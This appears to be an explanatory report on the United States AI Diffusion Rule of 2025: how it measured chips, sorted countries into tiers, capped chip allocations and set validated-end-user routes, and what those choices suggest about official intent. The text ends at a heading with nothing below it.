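# The United States AI Diffusion Rule and What It Shows About Sharing Advanced AI

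## What the AI Diffusion Rule was and how a rule can show intent

The AI Diffusion Rule was a United States export regulation that limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could obtain and who could hold the most capable AI models. The Biden administration released it on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, under the formal title "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion". "Diffusion" refers to the spread of the technology around the world. The Trump administration announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule, and repealed it in November 2026, so the restrictions were never applied.

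The document is still unusually explicit. In it, American officials specified how much AI computing power nearly every country could have and on what terms, which governments mostly leave vague. Readers can therefore ask how the United States meant AI power to be distributed, and whether the allocation fits the reasons officials gave for it.

### Chips, weights and licences

Developers train a large AI model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations on thousands of specialised chips, which work together in a data centre as a cluster. They need the same kind of chip to run the model for users. A country's stock of these chips sets a rough limit on what it can build and run at home, though its companies can also rent computing power abroad.

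Training an AI model produces a long list of numbers called the model weights. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, describes them in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) as parameters that make the results of certain operations count for more or for less. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model without paying to train it again. Customs officers can count chips because they are physical goods, but weights are a file that a thief or a careless employee can copy.

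The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issued the rule. In the preamble to *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS argued that advanced models could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. It also expected them to bring large economic and social benefits in the hands of "validated entities operating under secure conditions". Because BIS held both beliefs, it had to share the technology while restricting some of it.

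BIS gets its power from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. As GAO explains, the act gives the president authority over exports of sensitive technology and has him exercise it mainly through Commerce, which keeps a list of controlled items and decides which of them need a licence. An export licence permits a particular sale, and to apply for one the seller tells BIS what it wants to ship, to whom and for what use. The controls still apply after goods leave the United States, so a foreign firm may need an American licence to resell a chip to another country or to a different company in its own.

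When BIS requires a licence, it also publishes how it will treat applications. Under a presumption of approval, it grants the licence unless it finds a reason to refuse. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses unless the applicant can make an exceptional case. Case-by-case review has no presumption either way. A licence exception removes the need to apply for sales that meet published conditions. Changing the presumption can matter as much as changing whether a licence is required. For example, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, though sellers needed a licence both before and after.

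The AI Diffusion Rule would have reached few chips if it had covered only goods made in America, because factories in Taiwan make most advanced chips. US law covers those chips through the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export controls to foreign-made items that meet two conditions. First, the maker must have used specified American technology or software directly, or used a plant whose essential equipment is itself a product of that technology. Second, the item must be going to a covered destination. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), whose operative text is reproduced in the document archive AGORA, sets the destination for advanced chips as "any location worldwide". A chip shipped directly from a Taiwanese factory to a data centre in Brazil therefore still needed a licence or an exception.

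BIS had used the same method for some chipmaking equipment in December 2024, and in the Diffusion Rule it added a version for model weights. This version treated a foreign data centre full of controlled chips as the factory and a sufficiently advanced model trained there as the product. It also covered fine-tuned versions of such models (copies that a developer has trained further).

### The unit of account and the three tiers

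BIS measured chips by computing power, because a count of chips would treat a weak one and a strong one alike. Its unit is total processing performance (TPP). The law firm Mayer Brown, in *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all the processing units on the chip.

MacTOPS measures how many trillions of multiply-and-add steps, the basic arithmetic of a neural network, a chip does per second. Bit length is the size of the numbers in that arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip of the time, does roughly 494 trillion such steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494 × 16, or about 15,800. TPP figures run into the hundreds of millions, so they are easier to understand when divided by 15,800 and given as H100 equivalents.

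The formula leaves out memory, which also affects how fast a chip can run a large model. Two chips with the same arithmetic speed get the same score even if one has much more memory. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates 12 million TPP with about 750 H100s or 750 H200s, although the H200, the H100's successor, has more memory. An H100 equivalent is therefore a legal measure and only a fair guide to what a data centre can do.

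BIS used this unit to divide the world into three tiers. The first tier, the United States and 18 named partners, could buy chips almost without limit. The third tier, Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo (China and Russia among them), faced a presumption of denial. Every other country was in the second tier, where BIS would presume approval up to a cap for 2025 to 2027 and refuse anything above it, though data-centre companies could win separate approval to build beyond the cap. A company had the status of its ultimate parent's home country, so the German subsidiary of a Chinese firm was treated as Chinese.

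### From the first China controls to repeal

The Diffusion Rule was a late step in a series of US export controls on chips. In October 2022 BIS restricted exports of advanced chips to China. A year later it tightened the restrictions to close loopholes and to limit Beijing's ability to buy or make high-end chips of military value, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023). From 17 November 2023 BIS also required licences for sales to Chinese-owned firms outside China. The Diffusion Rule extended the licence requirement from China and a few dozen other countries to the whole world.

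BIS released the rule on 13 January 2025 and published it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, two days later. It was an interim final rule, which takes legal effect while the agency is still collecting comments and may revise it. Exporters did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, the last day for comments, and some security requirements did not apply until January 2026. BIS said it delayed compliance to give companies time to study the rule and comment on it. The delay also let the new administration, which took office on 20 January, decide whether anyone would have to comply.

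On 13 May 2025, two days before the deadline, Commerce announced that it had told its officials not to enforce the rule and that it planned to replace it. This did not repeal the rule, because an agency needs a new regulation to repeal an old one, and BIS did not issue one for another eighteen months. News reports still treated the announcement as a repeal. The first sentence of ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*, for example, describes the department as rescinding the rule.

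GAO found that Commerce wrote in the web version of its press release that it had "announced" a rescission, but in the PDF version, dated a day earlier, that it had "initiated" one. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the announcement was itself a rule, which Commerce would have had to submit to Congress. Commerce replied that it had only begun a process and that the Diffusion Rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. In its decision of 12 May 2026, GAO agreed that the Diffusion Rule would remain legally in effect until Commerce completed a repeal, but held that the policy of non-enforcement was final and was itself a rule that had to be submitted to Congress.

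The Diffusion Rule caused trouble for exporters because it remained in force on paper after BIS stopped enforcing it. In drafting the rule, BIS had moved part of the 2023 requirement for Chinese-owned firms abroad to a different section of the regulations. When enforcement stopped, companies asked whether the older requirement had lapsed too, as Holland & Knight (2026) reports. BIS answered on 31 May 2026 that it had not, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). In practice, exporters between May 2025 and November 2026 faced a licence requirement for about 40 countries and for companies anywhere with a Chinese or other embargoed parent, according to the summary in Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

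BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 as part of a new rule on remote access to chips, which took effect the day it was published, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the worldwide licence requirement, the control on model weights and the main exceptions among the parts that BIS removed.

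In the new rule, BIS wrote that the old one "has never been enforced" (quoted in The Vanguard USA). However, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that the licence exceptions and authorisations were available from publication, so that companies able to move quickly could use them. For about four months, some of the permissive parts were open to anyone who wanted them, but BIS never applied the caps or the worldwide licence requirement to anybody.

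### Inferring intent from an allocation

Officials rarely state the whole purpose of a scheme, and they write what they publish for allies, companies, courts and rivals. The scheme itself is a second source of evidence about its purpose. Revealed intent, like revealed preference in economics, is what the allocations suggest the scheme's makers wanted, as distinct from what they said.

A feature of the rule is evidence of its purpose only if it fits one purpose better than another. The presumption of denial for China is nearly useless as evidence about the rest of the rule, because officials would have wanted it whether they cared most about Chinese weapons, American commercial advantage or keeping the number of advanced AI developers small. A cap on a friendly country with no arms embargo is more informative, since fear of the Chinese military does not obviously call for one. But fear of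 smuggling through that country might call for a cap, so this feature also needs to be checked against others.

The list of 18 countries is the natural place to start looking for intent, because officials had to either include each partner or leave it out, whereas in speeches they could praise them all. According to Mayer Brown, the official basis for inclusion was a country's measures against diversion (the resale or smuggling of chips to forbidden buyers) and its common security and foreign policy interests with the United States. If two countries look alike on those counts but BIS placed them differently, some other consideration probably explains the difference.

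A rule's numerical limits are harder to dismiss as a gesture, but they show intent only when compared with actual computing capacity. A cap restrains a country if it is below what its companies already plan to build, but it is a formality if it is far above anything the country would buy. The form of a limit can also show intent. BIS limited second-tier countries to a fixed amount of total processing performance, which suggests it was worried about what someone could do with a cluster of a given size. It limited the largest data-centre operators by the share of their chips that they could place abroad, according to its press release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). Under a share limit, a company can place more chips abroad as its total grows, which fits better with a wish to preserve a relative lead.

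A rule's exemptions can show what officials were unwilling to sacrifice or did not fear. BIS let manufacturers ship chips for production and storage without a licence, except to embargoed countries, which suggests it was concerned about the supply chain. It also exempted small orders, which could equally reflect generosity or a wish to avoid reviewing thousands of minor purchases.

Stated reasons deserve most weight when they are specific enough to be proved wrong. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in the same press release that the rule "ensures frontier AI training infrastructure remains in the United States and closely allied countries", and anyone can compare that claim with the caps. Appeals to national security are much less informative. BIS quotes the 2018 act, under which national security requires American leadership in science, technology and manufacturing.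 Under such a statute, an agency can use the same words to describe protecting against biological weapons and protecting market share, and it has a legal motive to do so.

The best check on a rule's intent would normally be how the agency later applied it, such as whether BIS granted licences freely, raised caps on request, or punished evasion. Because the rule was not enforced, most of that evidence does not exist. The rule's presumptions left officials room for judgement, and nobody knows how they would have used it. The text is therefore good evidence of the rule's design but weak evidence of how chips would have been distributed.

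"The United States intended" is at best shorthand for what several offices were willing to accept. BIS signed the rule, but its terms called for the Departments of State, Energy and Defense to join in reviewing the caps each year, and officials in different departments can support the same clause for different reasons. The agency that issues a rule also may not have written it. When BIS (2026) released the rule that replaced this one, it attributed both the drafting and the instruction to draft to the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a sign of disagreement inside the government. BIS's press release of January 2025 has no such attribution, but that does not prove that everyone agreed.

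The text was not meant to be final either. The Federal Register entry from BIS (2025) records 67 public comments. BIS declined to set caps beyond the first three years, citing changes in security needs, geopolitics and the industry. It also left an empty list in the regulations for countries that might earn a higher cap by making security commitments to the US government. Some of the numbers may therefore have been opening positions in a negotiation, stricter than officials expected the final ones to be.

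The Trump administration dropped the Biden administration's rule in May 2025, but that decision does not show that Biden officials never meant their caps seriously. Policies that both administrations adopted are a better guide to intent. Both required licences for Chinese-owned firms wherever they operated, which is fair evidence of an aim that outlasted one presidency. The Trump administration did not endorse the caps on second-tier countries, so the case for what they were meant to do has to rest mainly on the text and statements of January 2025.

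## Which countries were placed in which tier

BIS drew up a new list for the first tier of the AI Diffusion Rule, took the third tier from a country group already defined in export law, and put every other country in the second tier. The first tier consisted of Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

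The Diffusion Rule capped advanced chip purchases by countries that BIS had not named. Under the earlier American controls, from October 2023, those countries could buy the chips freely, and only countries that BIS had put in a group of concern needed licences. *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas 2025), a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the starting point of the controls as "a simple line drawn around China and a small handful of countries", although by 2023 the number of countries had grown to about 40.

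BIS wrote in the preamble that it was making "minimal changes" for the first tier and no changes to the strict chip rules for embargoed countries. The new chip restrictions therefore fell almost entirely on the countries in between. Subtracting the other two groups from the 193 members of the United Nations leaves roughly 150 such countries, most of which had needed no licence before.

Two law firms published slightly different lists of the third tier. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) and Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* both include Macau and 21 countries: Afghanistan, Belarus, Cambodia, the Central African Republic, China, Cuba, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea, Haiti, Iran, Iraq, Lebanon, Libya, North Korea, Russia, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Syria, Venezuela and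 Zimbabwe. Gibson Dunn adds Burma and Cyprus, and Perkins Coie adds Nicaragua. With Cyprus in the third tier, Gibson Dunn's list has European Union members in all three tiers. The third tier follows American arms embargoes, so if Cyprus was in it, its placement was carried over from arms policy and probably had nothing to do with AI.

### The published criteria

BIS gives two conditions for the first tier. The government must have "implemented measures to prevent diversion of advanced technologies". The country must also have an "ecosystem" that helps and encourages firms to use advanced AI models to advance the security and foreign policy aims the United States shares with its allies and partners. The second condition concerns what a country's companies are likely to do with the models, so good relations with Washington are not enough to meet it.

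Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) describes the ecosystem condition differently in its account of the controls on model weights. It reports that BIS thought companies should be encouraged to maximise their economic benefit by using AI models. If the paraphrase is accurate, BIS counted commercial use of AI in a country's favour as well as security ties.

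BIS set no threshold for either condition, and it named the countries without giving a score or a reason for any of them. Almost every country with an export control office has taken some measures against diversion. A reader could use the same two conditions to defend several other lists just as well.

Gibson Dunn offers an explanation that is easier to test. In the firm's view, the US government believed that the second-tier countries had not yet adopted the kind of controls on AI chips and computing power that the first tier had. This could explain some of the differences in how European countries were placed. EU members share one regulation on exports of dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses), but each country issues its own licences and can add its own controls, as the Netherlands did for chipmaking machines in 2023. To test the explanation on a pair such as Ireland and Portugal,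 though, someone would have to compare their national measures one by one, and BIS did not include such a comparison with its list.

BIS did not fully trust even first-tier buyers. It wrote that "there is risk" of theft or diversion even when the buyer is a validated company in an allied country with robust export controls. It therefore included the first tier in the worldwide licence requirement and then gave it an exception. To use the exception, a buyer had to certify once that it would not, without permission, pass the chips to anyone based outside the first tier or rent them to outsiders for training the most capable models. If a buyer's orders reached 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100 equivalents, the seller also had to send the certificate to BIS.

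### The list set against other groupings

In its press release, BIS described the first tier as "certain allies and partners". The table compares the countries in that tier with the January 2025 membership of some groupings the phrase might suggest.

| Grouping | Members in the first tier | Members outside it |
|---|---|---|
| NATO (32 members) | 13: Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden, the UK, the US | 19, including Czechia, Greece, Poland, Portugal, Türkiye and the three Baltic states |
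| European Union (27 members) | 10: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden | 17, including Austria, Greece, Luxembourg, Poland and Portugal |
| US treaty allies in Asia and the Pacific (6) | 4: Australia, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea | 2: the Philippines, Thailand |
| Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing partnership (5) | 5: Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK, the US | None |
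| Places important in making chips or chipmaking machines (selected) | Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan, the US | Israel, Malaysia, Singapore |

No grouping of countries matches the first-tier list exactly, but the group with US defence treaties comes closest. Sixteen of the 18 first-tier partners had such a treaty, counting New Zealand, towards which Washington suspended its obligations in 1986. But a treaty was far from enough to secure a place, since BIS left out 19 NATO members as well as the Philippines and Thailand.

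The two partners without a treaty are Ireland, which is militarily neutral, and Taiwan, whose treaty with the United States lapsed in 1980. Both are very important to American technology companies because Taiwan makes their chips and Ireland hosts many of their European headquarters and data centres. That would fit the ecosystem condition, but BIS does not give it as a reason, and two cases are little evidence.

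A role in the chip industry was not enough to put a country in the first tier. Singapore and Malaysia make, package or test chips, but BIS put both in the second tier. It could do so without disrupting production because it let manufacturers ship chips for production and storage without a licence. The same exception would have covered factories in Taiwan even if BIS had put Taiwan in the second tier. Taiwan's first-tier place mattered for chips that would stay and run there.

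BIS could also have used an older list of trusted partners, Country Group A:5 in the export regulations. Countries in this group, which include India, Poland, Portugal and Switzerland, can receive many sensitive goods on easier terms. Taiwan is in a less favoured group, A:6, along with Israel and Singapore.

BIS still used these groups elsewhere in the Diffusion Rule. According to the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), sellers who notified BIS of certain lesser chip sales had to state whether any resulting cluster would serve only companies from the United States or from countries in A:5 or A:6. A Polish or Indian headquarters counted in a buyer's favour on that form, but not for large purchases of data-centre chips. BIS therefore seems to have chosen the 18 names specifically for this technology, knowing that they departed from its usual list.

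### Seven countries that are hard to place

Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, Israel, India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates were in the second tier. They are not among the 19 first-tier countries, and neither law firm lists them as embargoed.

The strongest evidence that the first tier was not a list of allies is that it left out Poland and Portugal, which both belong to NATO and the EU. The risk of smuggling across Poland's borders with Belarus and the Russian territory of Kaliningrad is a weak explanation for its exclusion, because BIS put Finland in the first tier, and Finland has the longest border with Russia of any EU country. Portugal borders neither Russia nor Belarus.

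Switzerland belongs to neither organisation. Its neutrality does not explain its exclusion from the first tier, because Ireland is also neutral and was included. A shortage of AI activity is not a convincing reason either, given the research at ETH Zurich and at Google's large Zurich office. Israel is a similar case, with a strong technology sector and very close security ties to Washington but no defence treaty. If the published conditions decided these two cases, the condition on diversion is the more likely obstacle, but BIS offered no evidence on it.

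India's place in the second tier is easier to explain. It is a partner of the United States rather than an ally, and it has long bought Russian weapons, so officials could reasonably have doubted that its firms would use AI for "common" security interests. Singapore and the Emirates are trading hubs that handle large volumes of other countries' goods, so the worry about diversion there is obvious. Gibson Dunn notes that the second tier combined close American allies with countries that US licensing officials often treat as a higher risk for evasion.

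The rule's effect also varied among countries in the same tier. In 2023 BIS had extended its controls to a group of countries that includes the Emirates, so exporters already needed licences to ship advanced chips there, and the main change was the cap. Exporters to Poland had not needed licences before the rule. BIS gave both countries the same amount under what it called "uniform default country allocations", which did not vary with a country's size or its relations with Washington.

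That uniformity suggests BIS picked the countries it was sure of and applied a default to the rest, without assessing each one. It may have had no opinion about a small country with no AI industry. But officials probably discussed Poland, Israel and India and chose to leave them out of the first tier.

Labels in the official publicity blurred the line between the second and third tiers. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists restrictions on transferring advanced model weights to "non-trusted actors" among the steps against "countries of concern". In the regulation, however, BIS would presume denial for any recipient with its headquarters or ultimate parent outside the first tier, so the presumption applied to Portuguese companies as well as Chinese ones.

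### The headquarters test

BIS gave the first-tier exception only to companies that were located in a first-tier country and whose headquarters and ultimate parent were also in first-tier countries, so companies in the same country could face different limits on what they could buy.

If a Polish company's French subsidiary wants to fill a data centre in France with advanced chips, the seller has to apply for a licence. The subsidiary cannot use the exception because its ultimate parent is in a second-tier country. A wholly French buyer could sign the certificate and take delivery without a licence.

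The regulation then gives BIS two instructions that both seem to apply to the Marseille site. For chips going to a first-tier destination, BIS presumes approval and there is no cap. For chips going to a company whose ultimate parent is outside the first tier, BIS presumes approval only up to the country allocation and refuses after that.

The stricter instruction probably governs. If location overrode ownership, a Chinese-owned data centre in Marseille would also get a presumption of approval, which BIS plainly did not intend. The headquarters test would then fail in the case for which BIS first introduced it. It is still unclear whose cap the Marseille chips would count against, because BIS planned to add up the computing power "licensed to each destination", and France, the destination here, had no cap.

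The Polish company had two other options. Its subsidiary could buy a small quantity each year under the exception for minor orders, but BIS counted those orders against the ultimate parent, so opening more subsidiaries would not have raised the limit. The company could also apply for national validated status in France. According to BIS's published answers to exporters, companies from anywhere except Macau and the embargoed countries could apply for national status, but only companies headquartered in the first tier could get universal status.

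A French company building near Warsaw would also have lost the exception, because its chips would have been outside the first tier. But it could have sought universal status and built in many second-tier countries under one authorisation, which no Polish company could have done, even in Poland. The United States is on its own list because of the same test. Without that listing, an American company's data centre in Germany would have needed a licence, since its parent would have been outside the listed places.

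The tiers applied to the owners of chips as well as to the places where the chips were located. BIS justified its worldwide licence requirement by citing reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy restricted chips. That is a good reason to consider ownership when the parent company is Chinese, but a weaker one when a Polish-owned company operates in France, where any buyer using the exception would already have had to promise not to move the chips out of the first tier. For second-tier parents, the main effect of the ownership test was to stop a company from escaping its home country's limits by building in a first-tier country.

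### The empty list

Paragraph (b) of supplement no. 5, directly below the 19 names in paragraph (a), was for countries that had given the US government security assurances and so qualified for "a higher country allocation". BIS listed no countries there. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), a government would have had to commit to protecting advanced chips in line with American national security interests, and BIS could then have raised its country's cap to as much as double.

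The regulation refers only to "government-to-government assurances, as applicable" and does not list what a government had to promise, so each country would presumably have negotiated its own terms. The law firm Gibson Dunn expected the terms for the second tier to push countries towards Washington's policy on the embargoed countries and, over time, towards American security and computing standards. This is an inference from the incentives, but a reasonable one, since a country that needed more chips could not dictate the terms.

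A country whose government gave assurances would still have been in the second tier. Its companies would have had a larger cap but would still have needed licences and could not have obtained universal status. The supplement contained no procedure for moving a country from paragraph (b) to paragraph (a). BIS also reserved the option of seeking assurances from a government before granting a data-centre company national validated status there, even if the country was content with its cap.

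No government had joined the list by late January 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security last updated its *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025). Paragraph (b) was still empty in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), a copy of the regulations checked on 28 July. The empty list is poor evidence that governments rejected the offer. They had four months before Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule, and after that their commitments would have raised a cap that nobody was applying.

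### How the ranking was received

Morrison Foerster reports that the Biden administration went ahead with the rule despite objections from chip and AI executives, who said it would stifle development, and from EU officials, who feared it would limit Europe's access to chips it needed. The firm does not name the officials.

The rule would have divided the EU's single market, in which goods are supposed to move freely, by placing 10 member states in the first tier and leaving out the other 17. Under the first-tier exception, a French company could have resold its chips to a Spanish company in Madrid if the buyer signed the same certificate, but it would have needed American permission to sell them to a company in Lisbon. This would have applied to chips already in Europe as well as to new imports. The rule would therefore have given data-centre companies a reason to choose Spain over Portugal.

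The European objection is decent evidence that some partners saw the ranking as a restriction on them, even though BIS presented the rule as a way to share the benefits of AI with partner countries. It does not show why BIS drew the line where it did, because EU officials would have had the same worry about chip supplies whether BIS was thinking about smuggling, keeping the largest clusters in a few countries, or American commercial advantage.

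## How many chips each country and company could hold

A buyer's tier determined which routes it could use to get advanced chips, and each route had its own limit. BIS set some limits per buyer, one per country, and others as a share of all the advanced chips a company owned. The best-known limit, 50,000 chips per country, applied to only one route.

The limits covered only powerful chips. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, BIS counted a chip if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its performance density was at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, and BIS uses it to cover small chips that a buyer could combine to match a large one. The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the first threshold. Sellers still needed licences to ship somewhat weaker chips to about 40 countries, but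 those chips did not count toward any quota.

| Route | Who could use it | Limit in TPP | H100 equivalents | Counted towards the country allocation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-tier exception | Companies located and headquartered in the first tier | None | None | First-tier countries had no allocation |
| Low-volume exception | Any buyer without an embargoed location or parent | 26.9 million per buyer per calendar year | About 1,700 | No |
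| Manufacturing exception | Private firms making or storing chips outside the third tier | None | None | No |
| Ordinary licence | Second-tier buyers without validated status | 790 million per country for 2025 to 2027, or up to 1,580 million with government assurances | About 50,000, or up to 100,000 | Yes |
| National validated status | Data-centre companies headquartered anywhere except Macau and embargoed countries | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027, per company per country | About 40,000, rising to 320,000 | No |
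| Universal validated status | Data-centre companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the first tier | At most 25% of the company's total outside the first tier and 7% in any one second-tier country; US companies keep at least 50% at home | Depends on the company's size | No |

### Sales that needed no licence

Under the low-volume exception, a buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP in a calendar year, about 1,700 H100 equivalents. BIS described such quantities as well below what a developer needs to train the most advanced models. The White House said the "overwhelming majority" of chip orders were small enough to qualify, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organisations. But a few very large orders can contain more chips than thousands of small ones, so most chips could still have fallen outside the exception.

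The buyer had to certify that the order would not put it over the annual limit, and the seller had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s. BIS excluded sales through distributors and resales within a country, probably because the final owner would be hardest to track in those sales.

BIS did not limit how many buyers in a country could use the exception. Ten companies that each bought their full amount in 2025, 2026 and 2027 could together have imported 807 million TPP, slightly more than the country allocation for those three years. None of it would have counted towards the allocation. This makes more sense if BIS was worried about how much computing power one owner could assemble than if it wanted to hold down a country's total.

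Under the text in AGORA, BIS let first-tier owners, but not second-tier owners, count chips against the yearly limit of the organization that would operate them. For example, an American company that owned chips for a Brazilian hospital to operate could count them against the hospital's limit instead of its own.

The manufacturing exception, which BIS said was meant to reduce the rule's effect on supply chains, had no quantity limit. It covered only chips that a company was developing, producing or storing, and the company could not use them to train an AI model. Firms that a foreign government owned or controlled could not use the exception. Each site had to keep a record of the chips that came in and went out, and update it at least every six months.

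Since 2023, sellers had not needed a licence to send some countries powerful chips that were not designed or marketed for data centres, such as high-end gaming graphics cards. BIS also extended this exception to every country outside the third tier. These chips would not have counted towards a country's allocation either, because BIS planned to count only chips that it licensed.

### The country allocation

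A second-tier buyer without validated status needed a licence for each sale if it wanted more than 1,700 chips a year. BIS would presume approval until the chips licensed to the buyer's country from 2025 to 2027 totalled 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100 equivalents. After that it would apply a "policy of denial".

The regulation set a policy of denial for applications above the cap. ArentFox Schiff describes this as a presumption of denial, but the regulation used that term for China and the other embargoed countries. In export licensing, a policy of denial is normally stricter because it leaves the applicant no presumption to overcome. On the wording alone, a Portuguese company seeking chips above the 50,000-chip cap was therefore in a worse position than a Chinese company seeking any chips at all.

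The Portuguese company's one possible remedy was to ask to exceed the cap. BIS told applicants who wanted to do this to say so in the application and to name officials in their own government whom Washington could approach about security assurances. BIS could then raise the country's allocation to as much as 1,580 million TPP, which Perkins Coie estimates is roughly 100,000 high-end chips. The White House said that governments signing such arrangements would align their export controls, technology security and clean energy efforts with those of the United States. Clean energy has no obvious connection with smuggling, so the administration apparently wanted more than protection against diversion.

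The allocation limited installed chips, so 50,000 was the total for three years, not an annual quota. Chips that arrived before 2025 did not count, and BIS would stop counting chips that broke down, were lost or left the country. In one confusing passage of the preamble, BIS wrote that it would add up the chips licensed to each country "in a given calendar year", which would allow three times as many. But the regulation itself has BIS add them up "cumulatively beginning in 2025".

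Applicants had to attach a purchase order for the chips, and a licence would generally last one year instead of the usual four, so a company could not easily reserve part of its country's allocation for a data centre it might build later. BIS published no method for dividing the allocation among buyers and gave the host government no role in this. The chips would presumably have gone to whoever applied first. BIS set up a public table showing how much of each allocation had been used, and last updated it on 10 February 2025.

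ArentFox Schiff draws attention to the uniform size of the allocation. An allocation of 50,000 chips is about one for every 29,000 people in India and about one for every 13 in Luxembourg.

BIS probably did not regard 50,000 as the right number of chips for a country to have. In the preamble, BIS wrote that the allocations would limit diversion and "encourage such entities to meet the conditions to qualify" for validated status. A low limit on ordinary licences would have given companies a reason to accept the conditions that came with the other routes.

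### National validated status

A company with national status could import chips into one named country without applying for a licence each time, but it needed a separate authorisation for each country where it wanted to build. Its limit rose each quarter until 2027.

| Period | Limit per company per country (million TPP) | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949.5 | 60,000 |
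| 2025, third quarter | 1,266 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690.25 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481.5 | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| 2027, all quarters | 5,064 | 320,000 |

Every figure in the table converts to a round number of H100s at 15,825 TPP per chip, so BIS probably chose the number of chips first and then converted it to TPP.

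Each limit covered all the chips a company had installed in that country, so a company with 40,000 chips in early 2025 could add another 20,000 in the second quarter. These limits were separate from the country allocation. Several companies could hold national status in the same country, each with its own full limit.

BIS explained how it chose these limits, but not how it chose the country allocation. It estimated how large a cluster developers would need to train the most advanced models, then set the limits about 12 months, or one generation, behind. Each limit is therefore a rough guide to what BIS expected the leading developers to need a year earlier. The limit for early 2026 was 120,000 H100 equivalents, so BIS apparently expected them to need about that many in early 2025. By the same reasoning, it expected them to need about 320,000 in early 2026.

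The limit then stayed at 320,000 for all of 2027. If the leading clusters had kept growing through 2026, the lag would have exceeded 12 months by the end of 2027. BIS might have raised the later figures at its yearly reviews.

The regulation is inconsistent about what the host government had to do before a company could get national status. Under the section on applications, BIS "may" seek assurances from that government before granting the status. But paragraph 12 of the conditions, in the AGORA text, makes companies from second-tier countries eligible only "if there is a government-to-government arrangement" between their government and the United States. On the stricter reading, a Polish data-centre company would have had to wait for Poland to reach an agreement with the United States, however good its own security was.

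### Universal validated status

Only companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in the first tier could get universal status, and one authorisation covered every country outside the third tier. BIS committed to deciding complete applications within 30 days "as appropriate" and to adding no requirements beyond the published ones. It could impose further requirements on applicants for national status, depending on the country. Companies with universal status had to give 180 days' notice before chips went to a new data centre.

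The rule limited where a universal company could place its chips, rather than setting a fixed number it could have. The company could place at most 25% of its total AI computing power outside the first tier and at most 7% in any one second-tier country. An American one also had to keep at least 50% in the United States. The total included the chips of a company's parents and subsidiaries.

Under paragraph 6 of the conditions, the 50% minimum applied only to American companies with universal status. An American company that did not apply for that status could have used the first-tier exception to build as much as it liked in Norway or Japan, without keeping any minimum share of its chips in the United States. The minimum was therefore a condition of easy access to the second tier. The largest American cloud companies serve customers around the world, so most of them would probably have accepted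 it.

It is less clear whether the country cap applied to a first-tier company building in a second-tier country under an ordinary licence. Under the regulation, BIS would presume approval for a French company building in Warsaw because the company is French, but would also cap the chips licensed to Poland. In its answers to exporters, BIS settled only that chips under an ordinary licence would count against the host country's allocation. The White House described the 50,000 limit as covering buyers without validated status "located outside of close allies", which would include the French company. BIS probably meant the cap to apply, because otherwise a first-tier company would have had little reason to accept the location limits of universal status.

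### The limits applied to three companies

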